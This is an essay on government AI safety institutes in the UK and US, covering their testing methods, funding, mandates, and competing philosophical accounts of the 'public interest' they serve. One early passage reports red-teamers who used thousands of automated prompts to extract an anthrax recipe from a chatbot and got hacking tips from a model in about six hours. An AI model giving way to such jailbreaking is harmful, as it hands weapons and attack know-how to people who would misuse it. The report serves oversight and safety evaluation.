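# Advanced AI Safety Research in the Public Interest: Whom a State Safety Body Should Serve

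## What state AI safety bodies are and what they promised

A state AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to approve or ban them. The United Kingdom founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under both names). Its American counterpart has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2024, the UK institute counted ten such bodies in an international network.

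These bodies study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so they are in constant contact with a few developers of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What they do and what they cannot do

Most of the work is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, are meant to stop it from helping with something harmful. In its first-year review, the UK institute described three ways of testing. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. Human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, measure whether access to AI makes ordinary users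 better at a potentially harmful task. The institute uses all three because no single test gives a full picture. For example, a model might answer exam questions about viruses very well and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes a red team in London. When a chatbot refused to tell the testers how to make anthrax, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. When an attack succeeds, the testers send their results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

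Testers can do most good before a model reaches the public, so these bodies seek permission to test models before release, known as pre-deployment access. Developers often give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the US Commerce Department that houses the centre.) Evaluators can then measure what a model is able to do, including tasks it would refuse to do for a customer.

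The UK's AI Security Institute also researches ways to make models safer, which testing alone does not do. It lists work on how reliably AI systems behave as intended (alignment) and how people can oversee a system that does not (control). It has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers and gives away its testing software, Inspect.

The findings then go to officials and, in part, to the public. In December 2025 the institute issued its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stressed in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report was not meant to recommend policy. In a blunter letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that "current safety techniques have significant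 limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham's office published the letter the next day, and he cited it before a committee of MPs.

The institute has no regulatory power and cannot order anyone to stop. A Bloomberg column in Mint in September 2026 described its relations with developers as voluntary. A developer can decline to hand over a model, as Anthropic reportedly did that month, or release one that worries the testers. The American centre also works through voluntary agreements. Any power to compel developers is held higher up in government. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* mentions that in June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, after a dispute that also involved the Pentagon. A state AI safety body therefore gets results only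 if a developer fixes the fault, a minister acts on the warning, or the public hears of it and objects.

### The founding paper of November 2023

The UK government gave its reasons for wanting such a body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paper presented to Parliament in the month of the launch. The paper calls the institute the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety "for the public interest". It does not explain what "public interest" means, although it ends with working definitions of eight other terms, from "machine learning" to "sociotechnical".

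The closest thing to an explanation is the institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This is very wide, since it names all of humanity as a beneficiary of a body that British taxpayers fund. It is also rather modest, because minimising surprise does not require preventing harm, and the institute would fulfil its mission by correctly predicting a disaster even if the disaster then happened.

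The case for a state body rested on faults in the existing arrangements. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments hold. For example, judging a chatbot's advice on weapons requires knowing how the weapons work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology therefore concluded that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" that were "independent of commercial pressures". This is a good argument for independence from the developers, but a much weaker one for accountability to the public. The department's paper set out no mechanism for that accountability, such as a duty to report to Parliament. Ministers promised that the institute would share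 its findings "appropriately" and left the institute and the government to decide what was appropriate.

The programme's early evaluations were to cover misuse by criminals and hostile states, the strength of safeguards, the risk that people lose control of advanced systems, and what the paper calls societal impacts (bias, manipulation, psychological harm, and damage to privacy and democracy). The paper's definition of AI safety covers economic and social harms as well as physical ones, and harms to one person as well as to the world.

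Ministers were also explicit that the institute would not be a regulator or determine regulation, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or designate any system as "safe". They gave a scientific reason for not calling systems safe, which was that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities. Testers can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do so, but if they fail, they may simply not have tried the right thing. Withholding the label also stops developers from advertising their products with a government seal. The institute has kept to this position, insisting a year later that its tests were not "government safety certificates". As a result, an ordinary person who wants to know whether to trust a product gets no verdict from the one body with both the access and the expertise to give one.

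### The other promises in the same paper

The government linked the institute's safety work to AI adoption from the start. In the founding text, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also wrote that better safety would "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI in this country" and that the institute would deepen the UK's stake in a "strategically important technology". This is a legitimate aim, since people take up technology more readily when they trust it. But the government that pays the institute's staff is counting on adoption, which gives it a reason to hope for reassuring results.

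The paper also brought in the defence and national security community to help assess threats. Ministers had said that only a state could supply this expertise. But that community tends to work in secret, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of letting the public hold someone to account for the evaluations.

The government conceded that the institute's research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading companies had already pledged to give the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, priority access to their systems, and ministers hoped they would extend the offer. Ministers also planned for companies to lend staff to the institute, and suggested that it might act as a "trusted intermediary" where competition law or trade secrets kept companies from sharing information with one another. The institute was meant to be free of commercial pressure, but it would rely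 on the goodwill of the companies most exposed to it.

Three framings of AI safety recur throughout the paper and the later arguments about these bodies. In the public-interest framing, safety is something a state provides for people as members of the public, whether or not it is profitable. In the commercial framing, safety is a means to sales, adoption, investment or growth. In the national-security framing, safety is the protection of a state and its population against hostile or catastrophic threats.

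Often all three lead to the same recommendation, such as preventing chatbots from helping terrorists grow pathogens. But suppose the institute found that a product popular with British employers marked down job applicants from certain ethnic groups. The applicants would seem to have a strong claim to be told. An official who valued safety for the sake of adoption might prefer to raise the problem privately with the developer, because a scandal would put employers off. A colleague focused on security might ask why the institute had studied hiring software at all. The paper gave no rule for choosing between the three.

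### The UK institute from 2023 to 2026

The UK government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit. By its first anniversary, the institute had evaluated 16 models and run joint tests with its American counterpart. The government at the time planned to establish it in law, which the institute called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

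On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and tied its work more closely to security and crime, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the company announced the model. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release, according to the government statement in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

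The AI Security Institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet, though official sources disagree about this. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) fact sheet of 22 July announced the transfer, as Burnham's new government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and shared out its functions. The institute's entry on the central government website agrees. The institute's own site still names the old department, but only because whoever updated the text after the move missed that sentence. The same site lists Jade Leung as vice-chair, and she was appointed in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

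The figures for its money look contradictory too, mainly because they cover different periods:

- **£66 million** is the institute's own figure for its funding per financial year, and the one to use in comparisons.
- **£240 million** is a sum for several years, which the government announced in June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report places it inside a £2 billion package for AI, and Highways Magazine dates that package from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly, it comes to £60 million a year. The Bloomberg column mentions it beside the annual £66 million as if the two were separate, but they probably overlap, and nobody should add them up.
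- **£360 million** is the New York Times figure from May 2026 for the government money behind the institute. The newspaper gave no period. At more than five times the annual budget, it can only be a total over several years.

None of these figures includes the additional £120 million that the government announced in October 2026 in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), again without saying over how long. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times count of roughly 100 employees is probably a rounded version of that figure. Pay below the senior leaders reaches £145,000 a year, and many of the staff turned down much higher pay from AI companies.

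### The US centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), and the center then took its present name.

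The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). NIST's description of the centre does not include a staff count. Despite its small budget, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that developers had not yet released. Chris Fall became its director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, leaving an acting director in charge. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House.

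Its mandate, the written statement of its purpose and powers, differs sharply in tone from the British founding paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. The centre's tasks include evaluating risks to national security, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. The mandate does not mention humanity, but when the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, Fall said the agreements would help it expand "our work in the public interest".

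## Choosing a meaning of "public interest"

British ministers and the director of the American centre both claimed to work in the public interest, though their mandates otherwise have little in common. The phrase can cover both because it has several conflicting meanings. Two officials can both serve the public interest in good faith and still spend the same budget on different projects. Whoever writes a mandate therefore has to choose a meaning or say how to combine several.

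American scholars argued over the definition from the mid-1950s until about 1970, as Galston recounts in *An old debate renewed* (2007). The philosophers Wayne Leys and Charner Perry asked 75 lawyers, philosophers and social scientists what the term meant. Some answered that it was whatever a government did with proper authority. Others said it was the result of a fair procedure, the greatest total of individual interests, or a kind of public order that could not be reduced to such a total. Leys saw no need to choose, and thought officials should balance equal concern for everyone, fair procedure and the avoidance of needless conflict. That is sensible advice, but when two of these aims are incompatible, an official needs to know which comes first.

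### Sums and shared interests

The simplest definition comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. In his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he called the community a "fictitious body" and its interest "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". An official who follows Bentham lists everyone a decision affects, estimates what each of them gains or loses, and adds up the results. Nobody counts for more because of rank or connections, and an outsider can repeat the calculation.

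Weighing one person's loss against another's gain requires a common scale, and the economist Richard Musgrave, whom Galston quotes, reported that the newer welfare economics had given up on finding one. A safety body can avoid this problem as long as it only compares deaths with deaths. But if it has to choose between staffing a study of hiring software and a study of weapons advice, it must decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death.

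Some economists adopted a more modest rule, that a policy serves the public interest if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Almost no public policy meets this test. The American philosopher Virginia Held added that the rule protects the existing distribution, however unjust, when the public interest might require some people to lose. The economists' fallback was to require only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do. Governments often defend trade agreements this way, and a minister could defend rapid AI adoption by arguing that national income will rise by more than displaced workers lose. Those workers are unlikely to be satisfied if they never receive the compensation. According to Jaede's *The Concept of the Common Good*, Bentham himself came to see a related danger, that a government using his definition could sacrifice the wellbeing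 of a minority to raise the total.

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, defined the public interest without the addition. In *Political Argument* (1965) he limited it to the interests that people "have in common qua (in the capacity of) members of the public". In an example from *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973), a policy is in the interests of farmers if it is in the interest of each farmer as a farmer. A farmer may still lose by it for some other reason. Similarly, a shareholder in an AI developer may lose money when a safety test delays a product, even though she gains from the test as a member of the public, like everyone else.

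Held objected that Barry gives no role to people's net interests, which are what anyone would act on. If the shareholder loses more than she gains, it seems odd to tell her that the test is in her interest. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defended Barry in *The Common Good*, arguing that the common good cannot plausibly mean people's common net interests. He has a point, since hardly any policy leaves everyone better off once everything counts. But Barry's defenders must then explain why officials should consider people only as members of the public and ignore their other roles. *Deliberating About the Public Interest* offers political equality as the explanation. Citizens are all members of the public to the same degree, even though their interests as shareholders or farmers differ.

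Writers differ on how much people share in that capacity. Thomas Hobbes thought that everyone could agree on peace and the means to it. The law professor Edgar Bodenheimer, writing in 1962, wanted a productive community in which everybody has the chance to develop their abilities. The choice between these views makes a large difference to a safety body. Hobbes' view would cover preventing an AI-assisted massacre but probably not a study of biased hiring software, while Bodenheimer's would cover both.

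Barry also noticed that people tend to invoke the public interest on behalf of an indefinite group, whose members nobody can name in advance. Criminal law, for example, protects future victims, whoever they turn out to be. He called an application of the idea negative when the state stops someone from harming such a group, and positive when the state provides the group with a facility. Tests for dangerous capabilities help others take negative action. The UK institute's free testing software is a small positive case.

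The shared interest is different from the interest of the majority, and *The Appeal to the Public Interest* explains how their effects diverge over time. If each of a long series of policies serves everyone as members of the public, the incidental losses will probably fall on different people each time and roughly even out. A series of policies that each serve a majority offers no such assurance, because the same minority can lose every time. But where benefits are financial and grow with a person's existing wealth, even policies in the shared interest widen the wealth gap.

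### A moral standard, a fair procedure or a set of public values

*The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (Held, 1970) sorts the theories into groups. Bentham's is a "preponderance" theory, in which the weightier total of interests prevails, and Barry's is a "common interest" theory. In a third group, which Held called "unitary", a single moral standard determines what is good for the community, and individual interests that conflict with it have to give way. Jaede mentions God and the nation as typical sources of such a standard, and quotes a Nazi slogan, "general good before personal welfare", to illustrate the danger.

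Unitary reasoning about AI usually sounds more humane. Suppose an official believes that nothing could matter more than the survival of humanity. Every other claim on the budget then loses automatically, including the claims of people whom existing products already harm. Another official may reason in the same way from the survival of the state. In both cases the decision depends almost entirely on how likely the threat is and whether the project would reduce it, and the moral standard doesn't help answer either question. Held concluded instead that people must judge rival claims case by case, on the justifications offered, and that talk of the public interest makes sense only where a political system exists to decide between them.

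In 1955 the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a test of the public interest that many people still find attractive. He wrote that the public interest is presumably "what men would choose if they saw clearly, thought rationally, acted disinterestedly and benevolently" (quoted in Herring 1968, *Public Interest*). Galston explains these conditions. Seeing clearly means judging the facts without distortion by hope or passion, and being disinterested means giving one's own family, party or tribe no extra weight. Benevolence requires more than impartiality, because it means caring whether other people's needs are met.

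The test is not very democratic, since an official can apply it without consulting anyone. It also assumes that clear-sighted, well-meaning people would agree, but they may differ over the best means and how much each end matters. It works better for ruling out decisions, such as one made by an official who hopes to work for the developer under test, or by a minister who has not read the results. A state AI safety body exists largely to meet Lippmann's first condition, seeing clearly, on everyone else's behalf. Daniel Bell and Irving Kristol adopted his definition when they launched their journal, The Public Interest, in 1965, while conceding that people had done as much mischief in the name of the public interest as in the name of anything else. Nathan Glazer, who edited the journal for thirty years, admitted in *Realizing the public interest* that the experience had left him less sure of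 the definition.

On a procedural account, the public interest is whatever results from a fair and open process, such as a vote, a public inquiry or a consultation. Such a process might settle the question when wise people cannot agree on the answer. The American philosopher John Dewey had high hopes for these processes because he thought that citizens who argued openly and listened to one another would revise their views and discover shared interests, much as scientists correct each other's errors.

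But somebody has to choose the procedure, and that choice favours certain results. A three-week consultation that asks for technical evidence will draw responses mostly from companies with staff to write them. Keeping to established procedures does not solve the problem, as Galston points out, because it favours the status quo, which may not deserve it. *Deliberating About the Public Interest* raises the deeper objection that people can deliberate about the public interest only if, in principle, it can be identified independently of their deliberations. If the outcome were right by definition, the participants would have nothing to be right or wrong about, and nobody could complain afterwards that a fair process had reached a bad decision.

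Barry Bozeman, an American scholar of public administration, tried to combine a procedure with an ideal. In *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007) he defined the public interest as the outcomes that best serve the long-run survival and wellbeing of a public. He accepted that these outcomes vary from case to case, and within a case as conditions change. This definition alone gives an official little guidance, so his separate idea of public values matters more in practice. Public values are a society's broad agreement about the rights people should have, the obligations they owe, and the principles on which policy should rest. They differ from opinion poll results, and some members of the society may reject them. The usual sources are the constitution, fundamental laws and the rulings of high courts.

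The great advantage of relying on law is that an official can look up the answer. Laws against discrimination give the institute a public reason to study hiring software, even if most voters never think about it. Law is much less useful for new dangers, because no constitution specifies how large a risk of losing control over an AI system a country should accept.

### The case for dropping the phrase

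"The public interest" has so many definitions that some scholars concluded the phrase was worthless. Five years after publishing *The Public Interest Reconsidered* (1957), Sorauf nominated it for a list of ambiguous phrases "that would never be missed". The political scientist Glendon Schubert declared that no public interest theory was worthy of the name. Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom suspected that the phrase often meant only the speaker's own view of a desirable policy.

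Part of this scepticism came from logical positivism, a school of philosophy that held that only definitions and claims about observable facts have meaning. A positivist would interpret "this policy is in the public interest" as "I like this policy". Philosophers were abandoning the doctrine around the time political scientists took it up, so this part of the sceptics' case is less convincing now.

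The sceptics also had a political argument, which did not depend on a theory of meaning. In a 1960 passage quoted in Marshall and Choudhury's *Public Administration and the Public Interest* (1997), Schubert warned that believers in a higher public interest would widen officials' discretion and then rely on those officials to be good. Sorauf asked why anyone who could identify what was good about a policy should bring in the public interest as well. That is a fair question to put to the UK institute, because a taxpayer learns far more from "This test may stop a chatbot from helping someone make anthrax" than from "for the public interest".

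Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that every ruling class has to present its own interest as the common interest of society. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), the two professors similarly warn that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label. The AI Accountability Lab's *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* finds three overlapping uses of the term: helping public institutions to build their own AI, applying AI to social problems, and making existing systems less biased. Testing other people's models for danger does not fit neatly into any of these, so a safety body cannot simply adopt an existing meaning from that debate.

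In 1957 Schubert proposed judging whether an agency served the public interest by how well its decisions accommodated the people affected. He would measure this by how seldom they took their complaints to the legislature, the chief executive or the courts. This would be a terrible measure for a state AI safety body. People who never hear about a test cannot complain about it, so the most secretive body would get the best score. Schubert later advised political scientists to work on concepts other than the public interest.

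In the best-known reply, Richard Flathman wrote in 1966 that "we are free to abandon the concept", but that the same problems would then return under another heading. Laws leave officials with choices, and many American statutes explicitly tell regulators to act in the public interest. Officials have to justify their choices to people with conflicting interests. On this view, the phrase is useful because anyone who invokes it is committed to giving reasons that others can examine. A speaker at the Oxford Philosophical Society described it as the conclusion of an argument about what government should do, and one that excludes personal and party-political interests.

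This constrains officials by giving critics a claim to test, even though an inventive official can find a public-spirited reason for almost anything. An official might keep a bad test result private on the grounds that a scandal would damage trust in AI, and that this trust benefits everyone. That might even be true. But because the official has given a reason, a critic can ask for evidence that publicity reduces trust and question whether misplaced trust is worth protecting.

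From 2014 to 2019 the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs ran SyRI, a system that combined data from many sources to look for welfare and tax fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Several non-governmental organisations sued. Nobody in court denied that catching fraud was in the public interest, but the judges still had to decide whether the results justified the intrusion into people's private lives. They concluded that the results did not, and stopped the system in February 2020. They also rejected the ministry's argument that disclosing how SyRI worked would help fraudsters cheat it.

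Flathman's reply succeeds in a case like this because a court could demand reasons and reject them. The sceptics were wrong to call the phrase "public interest" empty, but the reply is much weaker for a body that decides for itself what to disclose, because that body can use the phrase without ever having to justify it.

### One budget and two projects

The definitions matter most when money is short. Suppose a safety body can fund only one of two projects. The figures here are illustrative.

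Project A would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, averting an expected 10 deaths a year. The disaster could strike anyone in the country. Project B would find and fix a fault that makes AI products give dangerous medical advice to people with a particular condition. It would avert 12 deaths a year among these people, who make up 2% of the population and already have worse health than everyone else.

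An official who adds up deaths, as Bentham would, chooses B, because 12 is more than 10. Barry's definition favours A, since everybody faces the disaster simply as a member of the public, whereas the people B would save gain as members of a particular group. A majority would also choose A if people voted on their own risk of death, because 98% of them get nothing from B. The other 2% would have good reason to feel aggrieved, since each of them would gain 60 times as much from B as from A. B averts 12 deaths among them alone, while A averts 10 across the whole population. Anyone who gives priority to the worst-off chooses B.

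Barry's verdict on B depends on how the project is described. If its supporters call it a check on whether AI products are equally safe for all their users, B seems to qualify. Everyone has an interest in such equal safety as a member of the public, since anyone may fall ill and join the group. A body that uses the shared-interest test should therefore expect applicants to word their proposals to pass it.

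A worse weakness in the calculation is the estimate of 1 in 10,000. The disaster has never happened, so there are no past cases to base the estimate on, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| True yearly cut in the chance of disaster | Expected deaths averted by A | Deaths averted by B | Choice on the sum |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 12 | B |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 12 | B |
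| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 12 | A |

An error much smaller than a factor of ten would change the choice. The projects tie at 1.2 in 10,000, so B loses its lead if the true figure is 20% higher than the estimate.

A calculation that accounts for uncertainty can still favour one side. An official might be fairly confident in the figure of 10 deaths, but allow a 3% chance that it should be 100 and an equal chance that it should be 1. The average is then 0.94 × 10 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.03 × 1, or about 12.4, and A wins. The two alternatives were equally likely, yet the high figure added 2.7 deaths to the average and the low one subtracted less than 0.3. Anybody who can persuade officials to give a very large estimate even a small probability therefore has a good chance of winning the budget. Some disasters may really be that likely, but because such estimates have so much influence, officials should show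 the whole range and explain the weights they put on it.

Experience will not settle the matter either. Project A has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster over ten years, so even if the project is sound, it will almost certainly have no visible results. Project B should avert about 120 deaths in that time, and a careful study might detect the reduction. A body that judged projects only by visible results would never fund A.

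The other tests are much less sensitive to the estimate, but only because they leave out information that matters. Barry's definition and the majority vote would favour A even if it averted only one death in a century. Strict priority for the worst-off would favour B even if A averted 500 deaths a year, because only about 10 of those would be among the worst-off 2%. Lippmann's ideal chooser would be less rigid, but two such people could disagree about the same table. The result of a procedure depends on who takes part, and the result of applying a moral standard depends on which one the official holds. Public values support both options, since most states recognise duties to protect the population and to treat citizens equally.

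### Conditions for AI projects, applied to safety research

Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari, two researchers in Berlin, have turned this literature into a checklist. They took from Held and Bozeman the idea that a project needs a justification the public could accept, and from Dewey the emphasis on deliberation. From the legal scholar Mike Feintuck they took the view that equality of citizenship is the central value behind the public interest in law. In their framework, an AI project serves the public interest if it has:

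1. a public justification that does not rest on profit, including reasons why AI is the best available solution
2. a design that serves equality and human rights, or at least does not undermine them
3. a process of deliberation in which the people affected help to shape the system
4. technical safeguards for accuracy, privacy and security
5. openness to validation, so that outsiders can inspect the system and its results.

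Züger and Asghari tried the conditions on two cases. SyRI failed nearly all of them. Project Connect, a UNICEF scheme that finds schools in satellite images to map which lack internet access, did well. It had added accurate locations for 23,100 schools and published its data. The two cases illustrate the framework more than they test it, because SyRI was already a notorious failure and Züger and Asghari judged Project Connect from its documentation and exchanges with its team. They acknowledge that they could not easily tell whether the citizens affected had any meaningful say.

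The conditions were also meant for systems that governments and others use on people, while a safety body mostly studies systems that companies have built. Much of the checklist still applies with some adaptation.

The demand for a public justification needs almost no change for a state safety body. Züger and Asghari exclude projects whose main purpose is profit, however harmless. Read literally, that would rule out every commercial frontier model, but not public research on those models. A body whose founders also hoped for more AI adoption could check a proposal by deleting every mention of growth and seeing whether a good reason for the work remains. Testing whether a model gives weapons advice would pass easily, but a project to reassure business customers may not.

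Equality becomes a question of whom the research protects. A single test can treat every group alike while the programme neglects the same people year after year, so a critic would have to look at the whole list of projects to find the persistent minority discussed in *The Appeal to the Public Interest*.

Public deliberation is workable for choosing research topics, but much less so for settling the details of tests. People can reasonably help to decide whether manipulation of teenagers deserves more money than cyberattacks without seeing any dangerous prompts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected the UK institute to seek advice from "a broad range of partners" on its first research agenda, and suggested that it might support a process for the public to report harms, but neither measure gave ordinary people a share in choosing the topics.

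A safety body needs two kinds of technical safeguards. It must keep models and dangerous findings secure, and its tests must measure what they are meant to measure. SyRI lost its justification partly because it did not work. An evaluation that repeatedly misses dangerous abilities is hard to justify for the same reason, and it also gives people false confidence.

Openness to validation is the hardest condition to meet. The Dutch ministry's argument for secrecy failed in court, but a safety body can make a stronger one, because publishing a successful method for extracting an anthrax recipe from a model could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. That risk justifies withholding the method, but not the reasons for choosing the test, the number of attempts or the fact that a model failed. Independent experts with security clearance could check what is withheld.

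### What the author of a mandate has to settle

A mandate that promises to serve the public interest without choosing an account lets the body pick one after each decision. If it funds Project A, it can point to the interests that everyone shares. If it funds B, it can point to the sum. Both explanations would be respectable, and no critic could ever show that the body had broken its promise. An author who wants to prevent this has to answer five questions:

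1. Whose interests count, including those of foreigners and people not yet born?
2. Does the body aim for the largest total benefit or for benefits that everyone shares, and which prevails when they conflict?
3. Which rights or minimum protections may no total override?
4. How should staff estimate the chance of a disaster without precedent, and who outside the body checks the estimate?
5. Who decides when these answers point in different directions, and must that person publish the reasons?

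A sensible mandate might draw on more than one theory. It could make shared interests the usual test, reserve part of the budget for severe harm to small groups, and require a range of estimates for every large project. That would fund A in most years while providing for the people B would save. Choosing this mix would still be a political decision, and an elected minister or a parliament has a better claim to make it than the body's researchers.

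The choice also determines what a critic can later check:

| Account of the public interest | What a critic could check |
|---|---|
| Sum of interests | Whom the body counted, where the figures came from, and whether the ranking survives a tenfold error |
| Shared interests | Whether the risk really faces everyone, and whether a generous description disguises a benefit to one group |
| Single moral standard | Whether decisions follow from the standard, though a critic who rejects it has little else to examine |
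| Lippmann's test | Whether the people deciding had conflicts of interest, and whether they had read the evidence |
| Fair procedure | Who took part, how much notice they had, and whether the body answered them |
| Public values | Which laws, rights or court rulings the body relied on, and whether they support the decision |
| Priority for the worst-off | How the body identified the worst-off, and how much of its work reaches them |

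## Deciding who counts as the public

Applying either Bentham's sum or Barry's shared interests requires first deciding which people count as the public. Officials in London and Washington have given several answers since 2023, usually in passing and without an argument.

The British wordings below come from the founding paper, Peter Kyle and Andy Burnham. Kyle, the technology secretary who renamed the institute, gave his in a statement that Public Sector Executive carried. Burnham's appears in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One American wording comes from the accord Donald Trump signed with six technology companies, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump used the other when he launched a federal task force days later, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’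 as US races ahead in AI*.

| Date | Speaker or text | Wording | Who seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK founding paper | "the UK and humanity" | Everyone |
| February 2025 | Kyle | "our citizens – and those of our allies" | Citizens of some countries |
| September 2026 | White House accord | "for the American people and the world" | Everyone, Americans first |
| October 2026 | Trump | "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans" | Americans |
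| November 2026 | Burnham | "elected governments serving the public" | Unclear |

Most of these speakers fitted their words to the occasion. Kyle's statement accompanied a speech to a security conference. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that even at the 2023 launch, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak praised the institute as right for "the long term interests of the UK" while his technology secretary promised help for policymakers "across the globe". Trump signed a text that mentioned the world, but his next announcement left it out.

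American officials otherwise mostly treat the public as Americans. The US Department of Commerce promises on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that winning the race for AI dominance will bring prosperity and security "for the American people". Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who heads the new task force, also wants to win the race for the benefit of Americans, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026).

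A mandate has to settle whom the body informs as well as whom it protects. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced that the institute would test models from any country. He said the government could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. The institute would therefore protect British citizens without telling them what it found.

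### Five possible publics

Suppose the UK institute finds a flaw that lets criminals use a chatbot to run convincing phone scams against pensioners. If the public means British citizens, it includes a Briton who has retired to Spain but not a retired Polish nurse who has lived in Leeds for thirty years and whose taxes help pay for the institute.

Defining the public as residents includes a foreign nurse who works in the country and leaves out a citizen who has retired to Spain. This is closer to how states already protect people, since the police investigate a burglary whatever the family's nationality. Ministers who say "citizens" probably mean residents most of the time, and a mandate should use the word "residents".

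Extending the definition of the public to allied countries would include pensioners in France and Canada. Allied governments can reciprocate, and they can usually keep sensitive information confidential. But alliances are a poor guide to who is in danger. English-speaking scammers may well target people in India and Nigeria, neither of which has a defence treaty with Britain, and a change of government can alter the list of allies without changing anyone's exposure to fraud.

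If the public is everyone affected, the Indian and Nigerian pensioners count too. Including future generations is a separate choice, because a body could care about future Britons and still ignore foreigners. Future generations have little at stake in a telephone scam that the developer can fix next month, but they would have a great deal at stake if people permanently lost control of advanced AI.

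### What a state owes its own people

Most people believe that a government owes more to its own people than to foreigners. The political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to explain why in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He noticed that states often treat their own people worse than foreigners. A government may tax them, conscript them or take their land for a road if it pays compensation, but it may not do any of this to people living abroad. So shared nationality can't just make every duty stronger. A state also isn't a club whose members take out roughly what they put in, because governments owe care to people too disabled ever to contribute.

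Goodin concluded that special duties are general duties that people have divided up. Everyone has some duty to protect everyone else, but this works better if particular agents are responsible for particular people, as when a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. The doctor need not think her patients matter more than other patients. National borders likewise assign each person to a government.

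On this account the UK institute is right to look after people in the UK first. But Goodin argued that when a state cannot or will not protect the people assigned to it, responsibility for them returns to everyone else who is able to help. Similarly, when a doctor doesn't turn up, her colleagues can't ignore her patients. Very few governments can test a frontier model, and most have no way to find out whether a new chatbot would help someone poison their people. The fewer governments have this expertise, the more people abroad those governments share responsibility for.

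Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit that "real AI sovereignty" meant using the best technology "for the benefit of your people", according to The Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing and Standards to Power Global AI Adoption*. This sounds like Goodin's scheme, in which each government cares for its own people. However, buying an American model does not give a country the staff or the access to test it.

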